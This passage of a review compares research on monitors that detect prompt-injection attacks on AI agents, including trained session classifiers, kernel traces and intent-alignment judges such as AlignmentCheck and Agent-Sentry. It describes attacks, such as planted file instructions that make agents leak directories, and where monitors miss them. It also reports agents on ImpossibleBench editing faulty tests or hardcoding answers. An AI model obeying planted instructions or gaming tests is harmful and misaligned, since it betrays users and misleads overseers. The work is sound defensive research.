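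Three of the detectors, GraphSAGE, GCN and GAT, were graph neural networks. These mix each call's numbers with those of the calls linked to it, then summarise the session by the mean and maximum of each number across all its calls. A plain neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and two tree ensembles (random forest and XGBoost) used the mean and maximum of the original numbers, without mixing.

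The main data came from RAS-Eval, a public test set of 80 tasks such as managing files and searching the web. It supplied 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In 7% of the attacks, the attacker changed only the arguments of calls, for example by substituting another file path. In 11%, the attacker falsified only the results, and in 82%, the attacker did both. A second test set, ATBench, supplied 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions. It covers 2,084 tools and a wider range of attacks, but its sessions typically have only two or three calls.

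### Metadata, content and order

On RAS-Eval tasks that were new to the detector, GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. Another of Zavrak's tables lists the 0.640 under GAT, but GAT's content score was 0.891, so the gap is large either way. The metadata score also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs.

The size of the gap is partly due to the kind of attack. RAS-Eval's attackers mostly changed the text of calls and not the choice of tools, which left little trace in the metadata. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent read private repositories unrelated to the user's request, and extra calls like those do appear in metadata. Zavrak's result is therefore good evidence that metadata won't reveal altered text, but much weaker evidence about attacks that add calls. Still, an operator who keeps no content for privacy reasons could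 expect little from a detector of this kind.

With content features, the simpler methods did surprisingly well:

| Detector (content features, new tasks) | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| GCN | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
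| Plain neural network | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| GAT | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.891 | 77.7% | 18.0% |

The two tree ensembles at the top use no graph. Their features are the mean and maximum of each number in the embedding across all the calls in a session, which don't depend on the order of the calls. Shuffling the calls within each session would therefore not change XGBoost's scores.

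The graph networks had only slightly more information about order. The links in Zavrak's graphs have no direction, so they show that two calls were neighbours but not which came first. This extra information helped little. GraphSAGE beat the plain neural network by about two points, and GAT did slightly worse than the plain network.

The study therefore supports reading whole sessions more than reading the order of their calls. Its support for whole sessions is indirect, because Zavrak didn't run a per-call check on the same data. A single very strange argument can set the maximum for the whole session, and a check of that call alone might also have caught it. The study also doesn't show that order is useless, because the attackers in RAS-Eval changed the text of calls and not their order.

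### Repeated tasks

Zavrak also measured how much the choice of test sessions matters. RAS-Eval contains many runs of the same task, so splitting sessions at random puts most tasks in both the training and test sets. A detector can then recognise a task by its tools and arguments, and score a new run by how it differs from earlier runs of that task. A task-disjoint split prevents this by keeping all runs of a task in one set. Zavrak used 70% of the tasks for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, and 20% (about 16 tasks) for testing.

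With metadata, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.898 under a random split to 0.640 under the task-disjoint split. With content, it fell from 0.992 to 0.891. Most of the metadata detector's apparent skill therefore came from familiarity with the tasks. An operator who saw only the random-split results could easily conclude that metadata is enough.

The higher figures can still be relevant for an agent that repeats the same tasks, such as one that processes invoices all day, because training on those tasks could help a detector. But the operator would need labelled attacks on the same tasks, which few operators are likely to have. For a general office assistant, the task-disjoint figures are the relevant ones.

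### Weak spots and a possible shortcut

Recall varied a lot with the kind of attack. In one run with GraphSAGE, the detector caught 87% of the sessions in which the attacker had altered both arguments and results, 82% of those with only altered results, and 36.8% (21 of 57) of those with only altered arguments. Because the last group was so small, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%, but it is clearly lower than the other two.

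This weakness matters because changed arguments can do serious harm without looking odd. If an attacker replaces guest-info.txt with admin-passwords.txt, the new call is still an ordinary file read. The features don't include the user's request, so the detector can't tell which file the user wanted.

The high scores may reflect a shortcut. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval come from one model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless ones come from eight. A detector could therefore score well by recognising how glm-4-flash writes tool-call arguments. A task-disjoint split wouldn't expose this, because glm-4-flash produced the attacked sessions in both the training and test sets.

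Zavrak partly checked for the problem by training a classifier on metadata to pick out glm-4-flash's sessions among the harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.41, no better than guessing. That makes the shortcut unlikely for metadata, but the 0.975 figure comes from text, which the check didn't cover. Zavrak acknowledges this and explains that there are too few harmless glm-4-flash sessions for a test within one model. Until someone runs such a test, 0.975 is better read as an upper estimate.

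Random forest had the best AUROC on ATBench, 0.784, and caught 61% of attacked sessions while flagging 21% of harmless ones. Zavrak attributes the drop to shorter sessions and subtler attacks. RAS-Eval may also be easier partly because it covers only one attacked model, and the published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Combining both test sets with 832 harmless sessions from a third source raised XGBoost's AUROC to 0.986. Zavrak rightly discounts this result, because a detector may just recognise sessions from the third source, all of which are harmless.

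GAT also performed worse with less labelled data. In a separate experiment on RAS-Eval, its AUROC was 0.944 with all the training labels and 0.800 with a tenth of them. That tenth is still roughly 350 sessions, about 300 of which would be attacks. Zavrak tried to reduce the need for labels by first training the network on harmless sessions alone, which are plentiful, but this gave no reliable benefit. With 5% of the labels, the AUROC was 0.556 with the extra step and 0.707 without it.

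All these detectors classify a session after it has ended, so they would detect the leaked email but not stop it. They would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. At the 2% attack rate used in the earlier illustration, XGBoost's recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 21%. Abbasi and colleagues also report problems with unfamiliar tools and new datasets.

### Learning only from normal sessions

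*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) needs no attacked sessions for training. It derives rules about the order and content of calls from normal sessions recorded at a gateway. One test agent works for a clinic, where it interprets a patient's symptoms, recommends departments and fetches a checklist from each.

1. The software sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which normal sessions use them. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact either first, so the tools for both departments go on the same level.
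2. It splits each session into short paths that pass from level to level. This patient's session becomes one path that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises the conditions for each path. From several sessions it might conclude that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis flags a new session if a path has an order that never occurred in the normal data. It also flags a session if the order is familiar but the conditions don't hold, such as when an agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The first check resembles Forrest and colleagues' 1996 method, except that the levels allow for harmless changes of order. The second check also uses the arguments and results of the calls.

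Liu, Ruan and colleagues built one test set for the clinic agent and another for an agent that files a company's purchase requests. Each has 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions. Half the abnormal sessions follow an unfamiliar order, and the other half follow a familiar order but have something wrong in the content. With DeepSeek-V3, the language model that did best on the clinic set, TraceAegis had a recall of 96.3% and a precision of 96.7%. The published figures are consistent with a test on equal numbers of harmless and abnormal sessions, which implies a false positive rate of about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchase requests. With Gemma-3-27B, precision on the clinic set fell to 72%.

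Session structure did matter in this study. Removing the levels lowered the F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) from 0.965 to 0.756. But the levels also help the language model write clear conditions, so the drop doesn't measure the value of order alone. The researchers also made half the abnormal sessions by breaking the normal order, so the data were certain to include anomalies that a detector could find by checking order.

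In a more realistic trial, a red team, which attacks its own company's systems to test them, targeted an agent that looked for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 sessions with a disturbed path, or 94%. This figure is recall, although Liu, Ruan and colleagues call it accuracy, and they give no false positive rate for the trial.

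Like the 1996 method, TraceAegis suits these agents because they have narrow jobs and fixed workflows. TraceAegis would flag every unfamiliar path that a general office assistant took.

### Procedural errors instead of attacks

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for mistakes by agents, though researchers sometimes list it among detectors of attacks on agents, as Zavrak does in a comparison of related systems. It defines three kinds of anomaly: the agent fails at the task, takes needless steps such as repeating an action in a loop, or carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. An agent could email the staff directory to an outsider without showing any of these anomalies.

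The researchers started with successful sessions from an existing collection that covers mathematics, programming, web browsing and similar work. They inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model write the rest of the session. Pairing each damaged session with its original gave 63,484 sessions, half of them anomalous. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning, and name the first faulty step.

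| Model | Macro-F1 | Correct step and error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B with training) | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for normal and anomalous sessions. The second measure requires the model to name the right step and describe the error in roughly the right words.

Training helped most with naming the step. Naming the step would also be useful for attacks, because an investigator who receives an alert about a 200-call session needs to know where to start. When the researchers left tasks set in simulated physical environments out of training and tested on those tasks, macro-F1 was about as high as with full training, but the share of steps named correctly fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

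The way the data was built allows a shortcut like the one in RAS-Eval. In a damaged session, the text from the error onwards comes from the researchers' tools and everything before it comes from the original collection, so TrajAD might locate some errors by the change in style. The results are evidence that a small trained model can follow a session step by step, but they do not measure recall for attacks.

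### A detector that never called a session harmless

Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on records in the OpenTelemetry format. Such a detector could be convenient, because many companies already collect these records. Of the 80,851 training examples, 35,026 were invented records of attacks and rule violations, written with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rest came from 18 public collections on security, safety and general helpfulness. (Zavrak's comparison describes this detector as a tree ensemble, which is a mistake.)

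The trained model correctly answered 74% of 70 multiple-choice security questions, up from 43% before training. Del Rosario then gave it 30 session records, half of them malicious, and asked it to label each as benign, suspicious or malicious.

| Model's answer | 15 malicious sessions | 15 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 10 |
| Suspicious | 6 | 5 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 |

The published false positive rate of 66.7% represents ten of the 15 harmless sessions. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. The empty bottom row matters more, because an operator who investigated both "malicious" and "suspicious" sessions would have to investigate every session the model received. The model called one harmless session "data exfiltration" because the agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, but it called a session that sent a system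 password file to a server named attacker.com only "suspicious".

Del Rosario blames the training data and estimates that 90% of it concerned attacks. That estimate seems high, because nearly a quarter of the examples come from datasets about general helpfulness and factual accuracy. But those examples aren't session records, so the model still had few harmless sessions to learn from. It may well have learned to treat any series of actions as an attack.

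A new prompt stated that most company workflows are harmless and included one harmless and one harmful example, but the results didn't change. Del Rosario concludes that only better training data or added reference material can solve the problem. This is plausible but untested, because Del Rosario hasn't yet trained a version on balanced data. The experiment shows more clearly that the model's good score on questions about attacks was almost no indication of its ability to recognise an attack.

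### Adding evidence from the operating system

A better detector can't make up for events missing from the record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concluded that even detailed logs don't always supply enough evidence. For example, the agent's own log doesn't show what a tool does in the background, so AgentSpy and AgentSight record system calls.

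King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much a record of system calls would add to evidence from the application. They ran a Claude agent in 4,047 sessions and saved both kinds of evidence. The application evidence consisted of the tool definitions, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript. The system evidence was a trace of the tools' system calls, averaging about 3,500 events per session. Each session ran in its own isolated container, so it was clear which events belonged together.

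The attacks included tampered MCP servers, planted instructions in files and web pages, and harmful requests from the user. To test detectors on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers repeatedly left one family of attacks out of training and tested on that family. XGBoost then reached an AUROC of 0.750 with system evidence alone and 0.850 with both system and application evidence. Adding system evidence to application evidence improved all ten detectors compared.

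However, three of the ten detectors did better on unfamiliar attacks with system evidence alone than with both kinds together. One of these, a trained version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest score in the comparison, 0.922. Falco, a widely used set of hand-written rules for servers, scored 0.572 on the same evidence, barely above chance.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. These are mean AUROCs across the ten detectors when training included the same kinds of attack:

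| Attack | Application evidence | System evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying credentials into a log unnoticed | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Planting references in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

When a tool copies credentials into a log, the transcript shows neither the read nor the write, so the application evidence is nearly useless. A reference planted in a document changes the agent's text but causes no unusual system calls. Manipulated preferences leave weak traces in both the text and the system calls, and a detector scores reasonably well only when it combines the two.

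Two features of the design probably favour the system evidence. First, a session counted as attacked only if a preset sign of the attack had appeared in the evidence, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs that sign consisted entirely of system calls. The detectors couldn't look up the sign directly, because their numerical features count events and ignore the names of files and addresses, but the labels still depend on one of the two sources being compared. Second, the tree ensembles' application features are counts, such as the number of tool calls, and include none of the text that made the difference in Zavrak's experiment. A detector that read the arguments and results might need the system calls less. However, the language models in the comparison received a text version of the evidence and also improved with system evidence, so missing text is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

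As in Zavrak's experiment, reading events in order brought no advantage. King and colleagues tried neural networks, including one designed for sequences, on the raw stream of system calls, and these did worse than detectors that used counts. The result may not hold for tool calls, because a session has thousands of system calls and usually far fewer tool calls.

King and colleagues treat a falsified tool result as undetectable by their sensors, because it changes neither the system calls nor the counts in the application evidence. Zavrak's text-based detector caught 63 of 77 sessions with falsified results, so a monitor may need the text as well as system calls and application evidence. King and colleagues' system trace, like AgentSpy's, also doesn't extend to remote servers.

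## Experiments that compare actions with the user's request

Most trained detectors judge a session by its resemblance to earlier sessions. Another family of monitors checks whether each call serves the user's request. In the wifi example, the employee asked the agent to send a visitor the guest password. Mailing the staff directory to a stranger isn't part of that request, so such a monitor doesn't need earlier examples of stolen directories to detect the theft. It also doesn't need a list of candidate goals, as goal recognition does, because the user has already stated one, but it does depend on the user being honest.

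### A language model as judge

Meta released LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards for agents, in April 2025. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta uses the safeguards in production, but they call AlignmentCheck, the check on an agent's goals, "still experimental". AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request, the agent's actions so far and a few worked examples. The model judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. AlignmentCheck therefore infers the agent's intent from its actions and compares it with the user's intent, without trying to infer what an outsider wants.

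The model writes an observation, a line of reasoning and a conclusion of true or false. In Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, an agent books an appointment and sends a confirmation, as the user asked, then tries to attach a malicious file to the email. The model's conclusion is "true", so the software asks for a human decision. If the conclusion is "false", the agent carries on. According to Abbasi and colleagues, the released decision rule flags the whole session if any step is flagged, so a long session has more chances to raise a false alarm.

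Meta's *AlignmentCheck* describes the tool as reasoning over the entire record, including the agent's written reasoning. When Abbasi and colleagues ran the released prompt, the record contained tool names and arguments but no tool results. Leaving out results keeps planted instructions away from the model judging the record, which might otherwise follow them, but it also removes evidence. If an employee asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the judge sees the account number in the payment call but not the file, so it can't check whether the number belongs to the supplier or to someone who edited the file.

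Meta's first results come from 2025 models and are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the release, the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. If both rates apply to whole sessions and 2% of sessions are attacks, about 40% of flagged sessions would be actual attacks.

Meta also tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without protection and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone. Adding PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that looks for attack wording in incoming text, lowered the rate to 1.75%, but the agents' task completion fell to 42.7%. AlignmentCheck alone thus stopped about five in six of the attacks that would have succeeded, close to its recall on the private data. However,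 Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck independently with an open model as judge and found that most of its alerts would be false at a 2% attack rate.

### The source of each argument

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) adds a second kind of evidence, called provenance, which is where each value in a call came from. In the honest wifi session, the visitor's address comes from the employee's request. In the attacked session, the outsider's address comes from guest-info.txt. An attacker can reword the planted line, but the address still has to enter the session through the file.

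Agent-Sentry, which first appeared in March 2026, works in five steps:

1. It makes the agent report its sources. Extra fields in each tool's schema require the model to name the source of every argument, either the user's request or a particular earlier call. The model must also state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these fields before the tool runs.
2. It sorts tools by what they do and who controls their data. Some tools act on the world, some fetch data that the user controls (such as contacts), and some fetch text that outsiders can write (such as emails). Agent-Sentry judges only calls that act.
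3. A tree ensemble, trained on labelled sessions, turns each of these calls into 17 numbers and estimates the probability that an attacker caused it. The numbers include the share of arguments from untrusted sources and the longest chain of untrusted sources behind any value. Agent-Sentry allows a call below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and treats anything in between as unclear.
4. For unclear calls, it consults a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier legitimate sessions. It allows a call if the values are on the list and come from a trusted source.
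5. A language model, Qwen 3.5-35B, judges whatever remains. It receives the request, the call, the reported sources, a few earlier calls and short excerpts of the untrusted text. It should allow a value that comes from ordinary descriptive text, such as an invoice, and block one that comes from a passage giving orders.

Only the last step compares the meaning of a call with the user's intent. The earlier steps mainly check for an outsider's influence and, like the trained detectors, also rely on resemblance to past sessions.

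Sequeira and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary list of approved recipients fails. Users of an office agent sometimes ask it to email a colleague named Lily. In one attack, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and a planted instruction makes it email Lily a message that the attacker wrote. The list has to include Lily for honest requests to work, but then it also lets the attack through. Agent-Sentry detects that her address came from an untrusted tool result in the attack and passes the call to the judge, which blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

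The weakest part of the design is the first step, because the agent that reports the sources may be under attack and could attribute an attacker's account number to the user. Agent-Sentry partly guards against this by searching the untrusted results for the text of each argument, which catches a copied account number but not a value that the model has reworded or calculated. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks reduce the reliance on self-reporting but do not eliminate it.

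### Agent-Sentry's results on new and familiar sessions

AgentDojo and a newer test set, AgentDyn, had too few tasks to train the tree ensemble. Sequeira and colleagues therefore had a language model write 757 tasks and 3,734 rewordings of those tasks for seven agents, including banking, shopping and GitHub agents. Combined with existing attacks, these gave 3,299 harmless sessions and 2,081 in which an attack succeeded. The table compares the tree ensemble with a simpler version of Agent-Sentry that uses rules instead.

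| Test sessions | Version | Harmless sessions allowed | Attacked sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tasks, held out of training | Tree ensemble | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Invented tasks, held out of training | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, neither used in training | Tree ensemble | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, neither used in training | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
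| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, one fifth held out at a time | Tree ensemble | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, one fifth held out at a time | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, same sessions for fitting and testing | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The results in the paper's abstract come from the last row. For that row, the researchers fitted the rules and the list of approved values to the same sessions they then tested. They did this to match two rival systems whose policies also cover the whole test set. That is a fair reason for the comparison, but it makes the results a poor forecast for new work. When a fifth of the sessions are held out, the rules' false positive rate rises from 4.9% to 12.9%.

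The tree ensemble has a false positive rate of 3.6% on the invented tasks and 35.6% on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which it was not trained on. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be about 35% on the invented tasks and 5% on the other two test sets. The second estimate is rough because it is based on only 126 harmless sessions.

All these figures come from replaying recorded sessions, so they measure how often Agent-Sentry would interrupt harmless work but not how often an agent would still finish it. After a block, a live agent might find another way to do the task, or it might spend a long time trying and fail.

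When the judge alone checked every action call in the invented sessions, it allowed 98.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system. The clearest benefit of the earlier steps is speed, since the full system sends only 3.1% of decisions to the judge and adds about 0.07 seconds to a session instead of 2.4. The earlier steps also make the system less dependent on the judge's prompt. With a prompt that the researchers hadn't tuned, the same judge allowed only 82.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

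### Intent that the agent declares

AlignmentCheck and Agent-Sentry's judge have to infer the purpose of a call. In EPISTEME, the November 2026 system for coding agents, Bobadilla and colleagues make the agent state it. Every shell command must carry a written reason of at least 20 characters and one of seven types:

| Declared type | Purpose | May it change files? |
|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | Look around | No |
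| `test-hypothesis` | Try something out | No |
| `verify` | Check finished work | No |
| `setup` | Prepare the environment | Yes |
| `change-state` | Make a lasting change that is part of the job | Yes |
| `revert` | Undo an earlier change | Yes |
| `cleanup` | Remove temporary files | Yes |

The software around the model rejects any command without a valid declaration. It compares the files before and after each command and records a contradiction if, for example, a `verify` command changed a file. It also marks any change to files the operator has protected, such as tests. The software keeps this journal outside the agent's workspace, where the agent can't alter it.

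EPISTEME tests the agent's intent only as the agent declares it. It doesn't compare this declaration with the user's request, so someone still has to decide whether the user wanted an action that the agent honestly declared.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested it on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests. No program that follows the written specification can pass, so the right response is to report the faulty test. An agent can cheat by editing the tests or by writing code that returns the answer a faulty test requires. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of these (90%), a reason the agent gave revealed the cheating. One agent wrote that it would insert a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

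The automatic comparison with effects found contradictions in only three of the 49 runs, and all three were already apparent from the agent's stated reasons. One reason it found so few is that EPISTEME requires the agent to state a type only for shell commands. When an agent uses a file-editing tool, the software assigns `change-state` itself, so the agent makes no claim that could turn out false. In all 33 runs where an agent tailored its code to a faulty test, it made the change with a file-editing tool.

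The 90% figure also doesn't measure the recall of a working detector, because ImpossibleBench's rules had already identified the cheating runs before two people read the reasons given for the calls that carried out the cheat. Without that help, a reviewer would have had to look through 6,998 calls. Bobadilla and colleagues don't report how often the software contradicted honest runs. They also had no comparison group without declarations, so they can't rule out that the models would have admitted as much in their ordinary reasoning.

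A declaration that admits to cheating is strong evidence, because an agent has little reason to invent such an admission, but a harmless declaration is much weaker evidence. Even when the declared type matches the effects, the match shows only that files did or didn't change as declared, and nothing tests the written reason. In the five runs that went undetected, the agents either described a problem with the test without admitting that they had edited it, or gave a general reason for changing the code.

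The experiment had no attacker, so it did not test prompt injection. Its commands also ran without network access, so every lasting effect was in files that the software could compare, whereas the effects of a leaked email would mostly be on someone else's computer. An agent that mistook the planted line in guest-info.txt for a real instruction might write that it was sending the directory because the file told it to, which would help an investigator. It might equally write "sharing the requested document".

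### Requests that leave things out

The request "Email the guest password to our visitor" doesn't mention opening a file or looking up an address, though the agent may need to do both. A monitor that blocked every unmentioned step would stop nearly all work, but if it allowed any step that could conceivably be useful, attackers could easily disguise harmful actions as part of the task.

AlignmentCheck leaves this to the judge's common sense. In the run Meta published with its tutorial, an agent fetched the user's latest message before retrieving details of a code repository. The user hadn't asked it to fetch the message, but the judge allowed this step as a way to confirm the request. Meta chose this example, so it only illustrates the idea. The broader evidence is the 2.5% false positive rate, but that was measured on Meta's private dataset, so nobody outside Meta can check how vague the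 requests were.

Agent-Sentry learns from past sessions which steps are normal even when the user doesn't mention them. This works less well when the important details are in a file instead of the user's request. A typical AgentDojo request tells the agent to read payments.txt and pay the bill, so the recipient and the amount come from text that an outsider could have written. In most of the invented tasks, however, the user names at least one such detail, such as the account number. The share of harmless sessions allowed fell to between 64% and 79%, which Sequeira and colleagues attribute to this difference and to unfamiliar sequences of tools.

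Sequeira and colleagues argue that real users would usually name a detail, but offer no data on real requests. People delegate to an agent partly to avoid looking up account numbers, so the lower figures may be closer to ordinary use for some agents. The judge is also only a partial solution because it looks for passages that give orders. Sequeira and colleagues concede that a forged invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place could get past it. They also exclude requests with several reasonable readings, such as "pay the bill" when there are three bills.

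ProvenanceGuard, which She, Liang and Kang (2026) present in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, was designed for exactly those requests. It looks for honest mistakes about the user's intent, not for attacks. It lets read-only calls through and makes up to three checks on the others, using a language model for each:

1. Does the tool fit the step that the agent is working on? A tool that sends money doesn't fit a request to ask Daniel for $30.
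2. Can every argument that should come from the context be traced to it? Exact copies aren't necessary. A payment of $1,700 is traceable if the user owes two months' rent at $850. The check skips text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
3. Is there only one reasonable action? If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so ProvenanceGuard stops the call and the agent has to ask.

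For a tool t and its arguments a, the condition in the third check is

¬∃(t′, a′) ≠ (t, a): Admissible(t′, a′)

This condition requires that no other call (t′, a′) also passes the first two checks for the same step. The model that looks for alternatives doesn't receive the agent's proposed call, so that it won't simply find reasons to approve that call.

One experiment compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a language model once whether the action was a mistake. The experiment used 11 models, and results were averaged over five runs of each test. One set of sessions came from Agent-SafetyBench and consisted mostly of requests with missing information. The other came from WorkBench, a collection of office tasks with known correct actions.

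| Measure | Single question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 sessions) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Mistakes missed, WorkBench (62 sessions) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Correct sessions interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench (34 sessions) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful sessions interrupted, WorkBench (326 sessions) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The result in the first row is impressive but has to be read with the third, because a monitor that always stopped to ask would miss nothing. There were only 34 correct sessions, so the rise from 10.9% to 14.5% could be due to chance, and She et al. caution against reading much into it. Not all the WorkBench interruptions are errors, since an agent can guess correctly what a vague request meant. Still, at a rate of 13%, the monitor would stop about one successful session in eight to ask a question.

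Stronger models gained less from ProvenanceGuard. With GPT-5 on WorkBench, it interrupted 13.2% of successful sessions, compared with 45.2% for the single question, but it missed 7.4% of mistakes, compared with 2.3%. The difference in missed mistakes is only about three sessions out of 62. These results suggest that the main benefit for a capable judge is fewer interruptions.

ProvenanceGuard starts from the agent's own plan. If that plan is based on a misreading of the request, a wrong call can pass because it fits the plan. The recorded sessions contained no plans, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct them from each proposed call and its context. A plan made this way tends to fit the call, so the first check may have missed some mistakes.

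ProvenanceGuard also treats planted text very differently from how Agent-Sentry does. It accepts earlier tool results as evidence for an argument, whoever wrote them. If a hijacked agent planned to mail the staff directory to the address in guest-info.txt, ProvenanceGuard would count the address as properly sourced. Agent-Sentry would count the same address as a reason for suspicion, but it would treat the visitor's address the same way if the employee had left that in a file for the agent to find.

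## Tests closer to the conditions of real use

Most of the detectors described so far did well on test data that resembled their training data and contained a large share of attacks. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues tested how detectors perform when attacks are rare, when the agent's tools are unfamiliar, and when the sessions come from a different source.

The study began with an audit of eleven published evaluations, including those of Zavrak's detector, TraceAegis, TrajAD, Agent-Sentry and LlamaFirewall. In the test sets that contained both kinds of session, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations reported no test on a second dataset. The other five ran only a partial one, for example with anomalous sessions from a new source but no harmless ones. Only one evaluation tested its detector against attackers who adapt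 to it. The eleven works came from targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so the audit may have missed better evaluations.

### The sessions and the detectors

For training, Abbasi and colleagues used a synthetic dataset that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, describe. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all 12,536 sessions, including the tools' results, for agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. There are four kinds:

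- 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions.
- 5,536 attacked sessions, in which the agent follows a planted instruction. In one, a customer asks about the fees on a loan, and the fee lookup returns a made-up policy about sending customer data to an outside address for verification. The agent then adds that address as a payment beneficiary.
- 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it.
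- 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that look suspicious. In one, an email thread mentions forwarding a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company and the agent does only what the user asked.

Even a language model has trouble judging the hard negatives. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama check the finished sessions, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because they contained suspicious content. A manual check of 1,200 sessions of all kinds found that 99.6% were correctly labelled.

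The second dataset consists of recorded AgentDojo runs by five models from 2024 and early 2025. It has 2,294 sessions in which an attack succeeded and 392 harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues separately scored another 4,987 sessions in which the attack failed. Runs by a version of GPT-4o account for 81% of the successful attacks.

They compared six detectors:

- The behavior model is a logistic regression on ten features, such as the number of calls, the share of calls that send or change something, and the length of the results.
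- The combined model adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order and also receives the ten behavior features.
- The word model is a logistic regression on the words in the arguments and results.
- The step model turns the text of each step into an embedding and reads the embeddings in order.
- AlignmentCheck, Meta's language-model judge, ran with an open model (Llama 3.3 70B) and with a commercial one (Claude Sonnet 5.5).

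The behavior, combined and sequence models use only metadata. For each trained detector, the researchers chose the threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data and did not adjust it on the test data. They kept AlignmentCheck's released rule, which flags a session if the judge flags any step.

### Rare attacks

On AgentDrift, the combined model had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision follows from the formula given at the start:

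precision = (0.771 × 0.02) ÷ (0.771 × 0.02 + 0.192 × 0.98) = 0.0154 ÷ 0.2036 = 0.076

In 1,000 sessions, the model would flag about 15 of the 20 attacked sessions and about 188 of the 980 harmless ones, so an analyst would review about 12 false alerts for each true one.

| Detector (tested on AgentDrift) | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
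| Behavior model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% (at least 77%) |
| AlignmentCheck, open model | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, commercial model | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The sequence model's AUROC is only slightly higher than the combined model's, but its precision is three times as high. When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, and a small gain in AUROC can come with a large drop in false positives. The word model's results on AgentDojo suggest that it has not solved the problem, although it appears to have.

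The 2% attack rate is an assumption, since the real rate is unknown. Abbasi and colleagues chose a range of 1% to 10% partly because their test set was too small to go lower. The combined model's precision at an attack rate of 0.1% would be 0.4%, according to the formula.

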